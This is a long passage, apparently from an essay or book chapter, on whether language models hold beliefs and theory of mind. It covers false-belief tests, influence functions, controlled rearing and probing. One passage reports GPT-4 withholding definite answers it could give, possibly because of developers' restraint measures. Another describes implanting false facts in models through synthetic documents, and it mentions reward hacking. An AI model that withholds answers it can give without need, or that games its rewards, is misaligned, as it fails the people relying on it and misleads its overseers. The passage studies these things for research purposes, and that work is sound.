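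GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When the sentence was about what Sam saw on opening the bag, it gave "popcorn" 100%. If a child answered like this, we would say she had judged that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. Anyone who says the same of the model is attributing that particular thought to it.

In Kosinski's early results, the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of 40 tasks and the second solved 70%. GPT-3.5 predicted the false belief correctly nine times out of ten, according to Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of training.

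The published version of his study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a much stricter standard. Each of its 40 tasks, all written for the study, combined a false-belief story with three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, plus reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight stories right. Two models of the GPT-3.5 generation solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, which matched six-year-olds in earlier studies.

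A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each story right would solve about 43% of the tasks. The 20% score therefore suggests that the earlier 90% figure overstated these models' ability, although the tasks had changed as well as the scoring. A model that has merely learned to say that the character is mistaken would get the true-belief stories wrong. Luck cannot explain GPT-4's score either, since guessing between two answers would solve about one task in 256.

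### Small changes to the stories

Before that version appeared, Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) made eight small changes to two of Kosinski's original stories. One was the story about Sam. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school, and Mark then moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly completed the original to say that John thinks the cat is in the basket. Each of Ullman's changes should have reversed the answer or at least removed the reason for it, but the model still gave the old answer.

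| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks it is in the first one | 94% |
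| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

The last change is especially informative because it adds almost nothing to the story. Anyone who can follow what John knows can also follow what Mark knows, because Mark put the cat in the box himself. But a system that had learned from many similar stories that characters look in the wrong place would give the answer GPT-3.5 gave.

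Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. We should not credit it with over 99% success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers. The comparison is good, but the stories test more than one ability. Ullman allows that GPT-3.5 might have misunderstood the scene or the difference between "in" and "on", which would make its answer wrong even if it could reason about beliefs.

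The experiment also shows that a small change to a prompt can change a model's answer. When GPT-3.5 had to say which food Sam was delighted to find in the transparent bag, it favoured "popcorn", the right answer, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported "chocolate". Ullman traced the difference to an accidental double space in the prompt.

Kosinski argued that either models that pass these tests have theory of mind, or the tests do not measure it and psychologists should reconsider using them on children. Ullman replied that a test can be valid for children and not for a model. We interpret a child's answer using what we know about children, who have received far less language than a model and whose minds we have reason to think work differently. Similarly, we can ignore a recording that tells us to have a nice day, though it would be rude to ignore a person who said the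 same words. The likelihood ratio is higher for a child's pass because a child without theory of mind would be much less likely to pass than a model without it.

### People's mistakes on the same tests

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model with people on several tests. Because the models may have seen the published questions in training, they wrote new ones with the same logic but different content. People and models scored almost perfectly on the false-belief questions, including the new ones.

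This result makes it unlikely that the models had only memorised particular stories. Memorisation also could not explain everything they write, because, as Millière and Buckner note, language models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But a new story with a familiar structure might still be easy for a system that has learned the structure. Sceptics say that models succeed on cases that resemble many training examples and become unreliable when the resemblance ends, which is a more careful claim than that models recite their training data.

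Strachan and colleagues also tried altered stories like Ullman's. The GPT models again did badly, but 757 human participants also failed on half of the alterations. Ullman had assumed that the changes would not matter to anyone with theory of mind. If they do matter, a model's failure is weaker evidence that it lacks theory of mind.

In the earlier example, the observer's probability that the model has the ability was about 0.33 after the contaminated pass. Suppose the model then fails an altered question, which a system relying on memory would fail with probability 0.8. Her probability falls to about 0.06 if a system with the ability would fail the question 10% of the time, but only to about 0.23 if it would fail half the time. She can't tell which failure rate to use without testing people on the same question.

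Another of their tests was about tactless remarks. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that the curtains in Jill's new bedroom are horrible, and the question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The correct answer to such questions is always no. GPT-4 did much worse than people, usually replying that the story did not give enough information. But when Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. They concluded that it could make the inference but had avoided giving a definite answer, and they suggested that developers' measures to restrain model outputs might be the reason. If so, knowing how GPT-4 was developed makes its failure weaker evidence that it could not make the inference.

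The Llama 2 model beat the human participants on the original version, where always answering "no" would have earned a perfect score. Further tests suggested that the model was biased towards saying that people do not know things, so its higher score did not give it the better claim to understand Lisa's mistake.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 researchers disagreed more about why models passed the standard tests than about whether they could. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) reports that researchers mostly credited the many copies of the tests in the training data, and that scores fell when researchers adapted the tests. This matters for much of the field because most of the 58 papers reviewed in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2025) focus on false-belief tests.

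Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, suspect that developers deliberately trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, because scores rose so suddenly. The sudden rise is weak evidence, since other abilities also improved from one model to the next, but the suggestion can be tested. A model trained on false-belief stories should attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, for instance when a container is transparent and the character can see what is inside. Pang and colleagues also recommend tasks that differ from the published ones in overall structure, not just in names and objects. For example, an assistant might help two colleagues with a report after only one of them has seen the latest changes. If it explained the changes to the other without being asked, it would be keeping track of what each of them knew in a setting quite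 unlike the published stories.

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new test about beliefs nested inside other beliefs, as in "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 matched adults overall and did better than them on the most deeply nested questions, which had six levels. Because the test was new, its questions could not have been in the training data, though related exercises might have been. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still considers it likely that the training data included the older tests, and reports that large models such as GPT-4 sometimes fail when researchers reword a standard story.

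These publications appeared in 2025 and 2026, but the scores they discuss come largely from GPT-4 and earlier models. Developers have since replaced those models, so these scores do not establish how current models would do. Ullman expected later models to pass his altered stories too. He warned that this would not settle the question, since publishing the stories, or a program for generating more, would give developers material to train on. A model might then pass the known variations without having learned to reason about beliefs.

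### What a failure to generalise can show

Grzankowski and colleagues examine two general strategies for debunking claims that language models have mental states. One, the robustness strategy, relies on failures like those Ullman found. A model that has an ability should succeed on every kind of task for which that ability is enough. If it fails on one kind, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

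Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this reasoning can be informative but deny that it settles the matter, because a system can have an ability and still fail to use it on a particular occasion. For example, many models could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive this word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a problem with perception, which does not show that the model is unable to count.

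People also make mistakes that resemble the models' mistakes. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. An old riddle describes a boy whose father dies in a car crash and whose surgeon then says, "That boy is my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Language models have given this answer even when the riddle is changed so that the mother died in the crash. Both mistakes seem to come from recognising a familiar question too quickly. We don't conclude that people who make the mistake about Moses cannot reason.

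Millière and Buckner give similar examples from logic. People accept invalid arguments more readily when they find the conclusion believable, and they more easily solve a well-known puzzle about applying a rule when it concerns under-age drinkers rather than letters and numbers. Language models show the same effects, and are less confident about the problems that people take longest to solve.

A related difficulty is deciding how new a question must be. Changing the characters' names in a false-belief story may leave it so close to the original that the model has in effect seen it. But a standard that disqualifies a result because of earlier practice would also exclude many human achievements, because people do better on familiar forms of problem. Grzankowski and colleagues think that anyone who uses the robustness strategy should say how much familiarity is acceptable, and that this is hard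 to do. They add that researchers must decide how far a machine's pattern of errors can differ from ours before we should stop using the same word for its ability.

These replies are persuasive about isolated failures, but less so if a model's success depends systematically on whether a question has been published. Suppose it solves 95% of old questions and 40% of new ones that people find equally easy. Contamination would explain the gap, but distraction and difficulties with tokens would not, because they should affect both sets. An observer should then heavily discount the results on the old questions, though the 40% success rate on new ones still needs explaining.

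### Explanations from a model's origins

The other strategy that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss, which they call etiological, explains a model's behaviour by its training or by the mechanism that produces its outputs. Some who use this strategy argue that the explanation makes mental states unnecessary. They might say, for example, that we need not suppose a chatbot believes what it asserts, because its assertions are just successful predictions of the next token.

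Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for such an argument to work. The explanation from training must compete with the mental one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must be the better explanation. They think many of these arguments fail the first condition. A neuroscientist can describe the nerve signals that made a woman reach for a cup, and it can still be true that the woman reached for it because she wanted tea. Similarly, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a reasoning task. A model might have learned to predict such endings by learning to reason.

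On the second condition, the explanation from training usually seems simpler because it doesn't appeal to beliefs. But Grzankowski and colleagues object that "it was trained to predict the next token" could explain anything a model wrote, so it doesn't help us predict what the model will write next. If we say a model passed a false-belief test because it has theory of mind, we can at least predict that it will pass other tests of the same ability.

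The likelihood ratio helps to separate the facts about training that matter from those that do not. Every language model learns to predict tokens, whether or not it ends up with theory of mind, so this fact alone does little to change how strongly a pass supports theory of mind. But finding Sam's story in the training data with its answer raises the probability that a model without the ability would pass, and gives reason to expect the model to do worse on stories that were not there. A mental explanation is still possible, since the model could have both seen the story and understood it. An explanation from training can therefore weaken a result even if it fails the first of the two conditions, because those conditions test whether mental states are superfluous.

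Other etiological arguments claim that a model's history makes thought impossible. Grzankowski and colleagues' example comes from the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, who argued in 2021 that a language model's text cannot be based on any representation of the reader's state of mind, because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Davidson similarly claims that a machine cannot mean anything without a history of interaction. If such a claim is true, the probability that the model has the thought is zero before any test, and no number of passes can raise it.

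Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might well learn to represent people's mental states, especially when developers adjust it to match human preferences. They also think cognitive science is too young for anyone to be confident about which histories thought requires. This is a good reason not to declare thought impossible for a model, but it does not show that a model's history is the right kind. Someone who is undecided about Davidson's requirement should therefore be less confident in attributions that depend on rejecting it.

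They cautiously defend attributing some mental states. If an interlocutor seems coherent and well informed, they think we have some reason to attribute mental states to it unless we learn something that defeats that reason. They consider this reasonable for beliefs and desires, which have modest requirements under some plausible theories, but recommend much more caution about consciousness.

### Signs of thought copied from people

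Contamination usually concerns a particular test, but training on human writing may also teach a model to produce the signs of a mind in general. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews have raised this problem for research on sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain. If a crab leaves a good shell to escape electric shocks, a biologist can count this as some evidence of pain, because the crab has not learned from people how a creature in pain behaves. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of pain, including descriptions of the signs researchers look for, so it might produce those signs whether or not it felt anything.

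Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober make a similar argument by comparing machines to mimics in nature. A harmless butterfly may have the markings of a poisonous one because birds take those markings as a warning. If we know that a butterfly's markings are copied, we cannot infer from them that it is poisonous, though it could be. Likewise, if a machine shows outward signs of consciousness because its makers designed it to resemble people, those signs alone do not justify concluding that it is conscious.

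Grzankowski and colleagues are sympathetic to this argument in the case of consciousness. They think training on people's reports of their experiences is plausibly a complete explanation of why a model produces similar reports, and that this explanation does compete with the claim that the model has experiences.

How far the argument extends to belief depends partly on what belief is. On a dispositionalist or interpretationist theory, a system that copied a believer's whole pattern of behaviour, including how it would respond to new information, would have the belief. The butterfly can have perfect markings without any poison, but on these theories a perfect copy of a believer's behaviour lacks nothing that belief requires. Mimicry can still mislead an observer who has seen only a short conversation, because a system can produce a few typical phrases without having the whole pattern.

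Representationalists allow that a perfect mimic, such as Block's lookup machine, could have no beliefs, but even on their view some behaviour is hard to copy without keeping track of the facts. A chatbot can write "I'm so worried about Sam" by following a common pattern, but to predict where Sam will look in a long and unfamiliar story, it has to use information about what she has seen. The state that carries this information might not be a belief, but it would serve some of the same functions. A chatbot's fluent description of a headache does not support a similar conclusion about pain, because the description does not have to depend on anything that functions like pain.

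The argument therefore applies most strongly to phrases such as "I believe" and "I'm fairly sure", and to displays of thinking. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this is weaker evidence that they reason than it appears to be. Millière and Buckner cite research in which the logical validity of these passages had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was correct. In some experiments, models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical passages. A model's success on new problems is better evidence that it has worked something out than how thoughtful its written reasoning sounds.

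The kind of training also matters. When developers reward answers that people like, they may reinforce signs of understanding because those signs impress people, which is close to what happens with the butterfly and the birds. Sounding thoughtful doesn't increase the reward when developers reward a program for running correctly, so a model's skill at repairing programs is much less likely to be a copied sign, although the model could still have learned to exploit a weakness in the tests.

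### The reply that people also learn by imitation

If imitation ruled out thought, it would rule out human thought too. Children learn to talk largely by copying others, and may say "I think so" long before they can explain what thinking is. Adults often repeat opinions they have heard. Grzankowski and colleagues note that even human creativity relies extensively on imitating and rearranging earlier material.

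Learning language may help produce the ability that false-belief tests are meant to measure. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* cites developmental psychology studies that found that some aspects of theory of mind can emerge as children acquire language. Training on text could therefore give a model a real ability, even though it is also a reason to distrust the model's test results.

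This reply succeeds against the claim that nothing a system learned by copying can be thought, but it is less effective against the claim that copying makes the signs of thought weaker evidence. A child's first "I think so" is also weak evidence, and her parents do not rely on it. They have watched her look for toys where she left them and seen her surprise when a toy was not there, and she belongs to a species whose other members think. A chatbot's user has much less evidence besides its sentences, so it matters more that the chatbot could have learned to produce them without the thoughts they usually express.

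## Tracing a model's history and setting it by experiment

An outside observer usually has to guess what a model's training text contained. Researchers who have the text and can train models on it can estimate which documents made an answer more probable. They can also control what a model is trained on, in a way no psychologist could control a child's upbringing. For example, they can train a second model without the documents they identified and compare its answers, or train a model on documents about an invented event and test whether it comes to treat the event as true.

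### Which documents made an answer more probable

The direct way to find out what a document contributed is to train the model again without it. Doing this for millions of documents would be impossibly expensive, so researchers use influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates the effect from a single trained model. Suppose that training had counted document *d* slightly more heavily. Per unit of extra weight on *d*, the estimated change in the loss on an output *q* is

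−∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*d*)

Here L(*q*) is the loss on the output, which is high when the model gives the output a low probability. The gradient ∇L(*q*) lists how fast that loss rises as each of the model's weights increases, and ∇L(*d*) does the same for the document. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the whole training text. It measures how steeply that loss climbs as the weights move away from their trained values, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The symbol ᵀ turns the first list from a column into a row so that the product is a single number.

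In a model with only one weight, if the document's gradient is 3 and H is 4, counting the document more heavily moves the weight by −3/4 per unit. If the output's gradient is 2, its loss changes by 2 × (−3/4) = −1.5 per unit. The loss falls, so the document makes the output more probable. A larger H would shrink the effect, because the rest of the training text would then constrain the weight more tightly. Many papers reverse the sign so that documents like this one get positive scores.

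For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used an approximation that treats the network's layers as independent. They applied it to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Ranking all the pre-training documents for even one question takes about as much computation as pre-training, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that required calculation, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

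They then looked for the answers in the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the calculations. For the larger model, they found the answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the calculations. A search of part of the sample found documents containing steps of the answer for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents ranked lower. The documents that ranked highly for slope questions often explained the method, as an equation or in computer code. At least one such document was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger.

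A document that strongly influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to other slope questions with different numbers. This was not true of most factual questions, nor of most control questions that looked like calculations but needed no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from text that demonstrates them, rather than retrieving stored answers. If so, the answer "21" is better evidence that a model has worked something out, because tracing has made retrieval, the main rival explanation, less likely.

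However, the sample was only part of the training text, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely for sums as simple as 7 − 4, which a model should not need an obscure source to answer. They also left out the fine-tuning data, so their rankings cannot show what fine-tuning contributed.

### Where the estimates fail

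The formula assumes that training stopped exactly where the loss is lowest. Developers rarely train a language model that far, and the loss often curves downward in some directions, so the formula's derivation no longer holds. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the standard fixes also change what the formula estimates. Retraining depends partly on chance, so the true effect of removing one document varies between runs. The scores can also miss the combined effect of a group of documents.

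*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) interprets a score as how strongly a trained model responds when a training sentence is given more weight, not as a direct prediction of what a model trained without that sentence would do. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which such estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effects of removing or reweighting documents.

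Sindlinger and colleagues checked the influence scores in cases where they had independent evidence of which training sentences mattered. They trained small models both on a full set of text and on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts or grammatical patterns. They then took the items that only the models trained on the full text had learned and checked whether the scores identified the removed sentences. To isolate a fact, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a false statement, such as "Paris is in Germany", from its influence on the true one.

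For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For facts, the best method reached 35%, counting a sentence as right only if it named both things in the fact, such as Paris and France. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", a simple keyword search was right every time, while the best influence method was right 30% of the time. Some of the apparent misses may be real influences, since a model can learn something about Paris from a sentence that doesn't mention France. But we can't conclude from a high score that a document stated the fact.

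Suppose an observer traces the reply "Hester Quayle was born in Peel", and the highest-ranked documents are about Peel, a town on the Isle of Man, and about other people called Quayle, a Manx surname. The model may have guessed her birthplace from her name, or the method may have missed the parish history. A different method might help. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model slightly towards and away from a text it has produced, then see which training documents become more or less probable. But *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim. Training a model without the parish history would be a better way to find out whether it mattered.

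### Training a model without the evidence

Researchers call this kind of experiment "controlled rearing", and *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) describes it as an established way to study how input shapes what a statistical learner generalises. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, used it to study a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days". They removed all 2,448 examples they could detect from a corpus of 100 million words and trained models on the rest. A model passed a test item only if it preferred the normal phrase to each of four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days", so guessing would score 6.25%. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, while those trained without the construction still scored 47%.

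The search might have missed a few examples. To test whether this could explain the result, Misra and Mahowald rewrote 300 of the known examples in an ungrammatical word order, as if a search for that order had missed them. The models' scores hardly changed, so a few hundred missed examples probably did not produce the 47%. The models seem to have relied on more common phrases instead. When Misra and Mahowald also removed phrases such as "a few days" and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go", the models scored the unseen construction as less natural. Removing a larger amount of text at random had a smaller effect.

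Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might help, whereas Dai and colleagues used influence functions to find them. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that directly exhibited it and removed the 60,000 most influential of the others, about 2.5% of the corpus. They repeated this for five models, and in every case accuracy fell further than when they removed similar sentences at random, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon usually had little effect on another. Influence scores can therefore identify a group of sentences that matters, even though they have weaknesses as a guide to single documents.

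A preference for one phrase over another is not a thought, but researchers can withhold facts in the same way. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on multiple-choice questions, counting a fact as learned only if the model chose correctly for all three wordings of a question. It had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text supported. They then removed every sentence that named both halves of a learned fact, and sentences that named only one half if that name was not too common. The retrained model lost 261 of the facts but kept about 400. They cite earlier research that attributes such results to models' expectations about likely answers and to what models learn from related facts.

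Other researchers have found that it is hard to withhold a fact from a model. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained without a set of target questions often answered them correctly, including some that seem hard to guess. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model could still give many facts in Persian when the researchers removed only the Persian training sentences that named both halves of each fact. It got some of these facts wrong in English, so it is unlikely to have carried those over from English. The researchers had to remove every Persian sentence about a fact's subject to be more confident that the training data did not contain the fact in Persian.

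If a model trained without the five documents about Hester Quayle still said that she was born in Peel, it could not be reciting them. But it might be guessing from her surname, and a lucky guess is poor evidence of a belief about where she was born. An observer could check for guessing by asking about another Quayle, from Ramsey. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) withholds much more by replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout the pre-training text. Anything such a model writes specifically about Hester Quayle should come from the current conversation.

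### A fact that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers withheld a fact but left enough clues to infer it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between a place labelled "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The distances fit Paris, but no document in the fine-tuning data stated that the city was Paris. The researchers then asked the model what country City 50337 was in and what people commonly ate there. It gave the answers for Paris more often than it did when asked about other hidden cities, which served as the baseline.

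The model did not write out any reasoning before answering, and the prompt contained no distances. A model without this fine-tuning failed at the task even when the researchers put up to 200 training examples in its prompt. They infer that the fine-tuned model probably identified the city during training rather than working it out from remembered distances when asked. The ability was unreliable, although GPT-4 generally did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks the researchers gave both. In a similar experiment with mathematical functions, the model never learned some of the functions.

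Nobody had written that City 50337 was in France, so the model had to combine the distances with information about Paris from its earlier training to answer. This makes its reply better evidence of a particular thought than a correct answer that appears word for word in the training text. On Koch's account of names, "City 50337" would refer to Paris even if the model answered that the city was in Belgium, because the researchers introduced the label by assigning it the coordinates of Paris.

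### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models evidence for 24 false claims. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They began with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then wrote 40,000 varied documents set in that world, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

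They compared this method with two others. One was a system prompt, written to be as convincing as possible, that asserted the claim. The other was a mechanistic edit, which changes selected weights to replace one association with another. They then tested how far the model treated the claim as it would treat something it had learned in the usual way:

- **Generality.** They set tasks to which the claim was relevant but did not mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.
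- **Robustness.** They told the model that its training had included something false and asked what it really believed. They also asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They trained probes on the activations for ordinary true and false statements, then checked which group the implanted claim resembled.

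| Method | Claim affects related tasks | Claim survives challenge | Probe classifies claim as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Mechanistic edit | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

The synthetic documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on that claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say simply whether this model believed the law. For more plausible claims, asking for longer reasoning made little difference. One model mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still answered 450°F.

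Role-play would explain some of these results, but not the resistance to challenge. When Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, it answered direct questions as if it were, but kept up the pretence much less well when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Models trained on the documents usually kept to the claim. In these figures, though, a model that often hedged could still seem to have a firm belief, because another language model judged the answers and the researchers discarded those it found ambiguous.

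The probe results also give less support than the table suggests. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by the synthetic documents. The researchers note that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief, since it could come from quirks of the documents, which used words expressing surprise unusually often.

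Later research also found limits to implanting beliefs. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model to accept any facts placed in a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model abandoned the facts under sustained argument more easily than models trained on documents about one fact. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested an implanted belief about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Despite the belief, later training on such exploits still made the model misbehave more widely. An implanted belief can therefore affect what a model says without shaping what it learns from later training.

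### Believing something that never happened

An ordinary model outputs 350°F as the temperature for baking cakes partly because real bakers use that temperature and people wrote about it. The altered model outputs 450°F, which bakers don't use for cakes, because it was trained on the false documents. The researchers know how many of these documents there were, what they contained and why they existed. They can also check the original model to see what the output would have been without them. So observers who still disagree about whether the altered model believes that cakes bake at 450°F cannot be disagreeing about its history.

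The implanted claim was never true, but that is no reason to deny that the model believes it, because the same holds for every false belief. Even Davidson required contact only with the kinds of thing a thought is about, such as cakes and ovens, and not with the state of affairs that would make the thought true. The case is awkward for a simple version of teleosemantics, on which a state represents what it carries information about, because the implanted state carries no information about how bakers really bake. A defender can reply that the state gets its content from its parts, which represent cakes and temperatures because of the model's earlier training. A critic can say that the state represents what the documents say, and represents it correctly. The model's code for a smart oven gives the defender some support, because the temperature in it is an oven setting and not a report of what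 anybody wrote.

A trainee cook who has never baked will believe that the right baking temperature is 450°F if her teacher and textbooks all give that figure. The figure is wrong and she has only words to go on, but if she plans a kitchen, she will still allow for hotter ovens. The false claim had similar effects on the models' plans and estimates, so the fact that it came from text cannot by itself show that they didn't believe it.

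She differs from the models in how she came to believe it. One lesson may be enough for her, but the models typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. She would also care who told her. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the models learned the claim almost equally well each time. Even a notice at the start of each document warning that its content was false weakened only the most implausible beliefs. A person who read such a notice in a cookery book would normally stop trusting the book.

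Like people, the models resisted claims that conflicted with much of what they had already learned. A critic could still argue that a state so insensitive to its sources is closer to a habit of speech than to a belief, but people also come to believe things through repetition and forget where they heard them. The comparison gives more reason to call the models gullible than to say they believe nothing.

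The trainee might eventually learn that her teacher had made the temperature up. She would then have good reason to check it, and if she kept setting the oven to 450°F, we would think her stubborn. But we would not conclude that she had never believed what she was taught. Similarly, when Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, the models' belief in the implanted claims fell only slightly.

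## What evidence from inside the model adds

Even a complete record of a model's training doesn't show how the training changed the model. A model trained on thousands of documents about baking cakes at 450°F might have formed a belief about baking temperature, or only a persistent tendency to write that number. Researchers can examine the model's weights and activations to find out which.

David Lewis gave the interpreter facts of this kind in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), a reply to Davidson. He imagined someone who wants to know what a man called Karl believes, desires and means. She knows everything about Karl as a physical system, but nothing else specific to him. Chalmers quotes Lewis's statement of her task: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest."

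### Thought logging

Chalmers replaces the physical facts about Karl with computational facts about a network, such as its weights, activations, outputs and history. His long-term goal is "thought logging", in which a second system takes in these facts and lists the network's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. For a chatbot that warns a user about her kettle, it might contain:

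- Judge (credence 0.9): the user's kettle is hot.
- Goal: the user does not burn herself.
- Action: warn the user.

No log could list every attitude a system has, because a system that believes the kettle is hot arguably also believes that either the kettle is hot or the moon is square, and endlessly many similar claims. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active judgements, or the most significant attitudes. A better log would also include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

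The entries in such a log need not be full beliefs. Chalmers points out that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, though few people would say it has a mind. A log of these "generalized" attitudes could help predict what a system will do without settling whether it thinks.

To write any entry, researchers need a way to tell what an internal state represents. Chalmers finds two ideas in most theories of content, information (what the state correlates with) and use (what the state causes). Probes test mainly for information, and interventions test for use.

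### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations. To look for a representation of hot kettles, they could give a model many short texts, half about hot kettles and half about cold ones, and record the activations in one layer. They would then train the probe to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. If it succeeds on new texts, the activations carry the information, but the model might not use it.

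*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains this problem using Othello-GPT, the network that learned to predict moves from transcripts of games. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But even if the network's activations recorded only the moves so far, a probe might learn the rules of Othello from its own training and use them to calculate the position. The board would then be represented in the probe and not in the network. Or the network might track the board in one part of its activations while the probe read the same information from another part that had no effect on the network's predictions.

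In an intervention, researchers change an activation inside the model to see how its output changes. After the words "I ate these", a language model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers change the state that seems to represent the plural and "apple" becomes more likely, they have evidence that the model uses that state. Interventions on Othello-GPT changed its predicted moves to suit an altered board, whereas changing a state that merely correlated with the board would have left the predictions unchanged. The interventions worked even for positions that no legal sequence of moves could produce, so the network could not have been recalling a game with that position.

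An intervention does not show that the model relies only on the state. The paper mentions later evidence that Othello-GPT combines its model of the board with a collection of simpler rules.

Looking inside can also show that a correct answer came from a cruder process than it seemed to. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, discusses how a small version of GPT-2 completes a sentence that begins with John and Mary going shopping and breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". It correctly answers "Mary". A person might reach this answer by considering who was there and the fact that people rarely give things to themselves. Researchers who traced the model's processing found components that together carry out a simpler procedure:

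1. Find all the names in the sentence.
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

Grzankowski concludes that this is closer to mechanical pattern matching than to thinking, much as Block concluded about his lookup machine. The finding also suggests a behavioural test. Suppose that in a test sentence John and Mary go to the shops, John needs milk, and the shopkeeper hands a bottle to someone. The procedure gives "Mary", although the answer should be "John". An observer who didn't know the procedure might try many sentences before finding one that exposed it.

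### How close current methods come to a log

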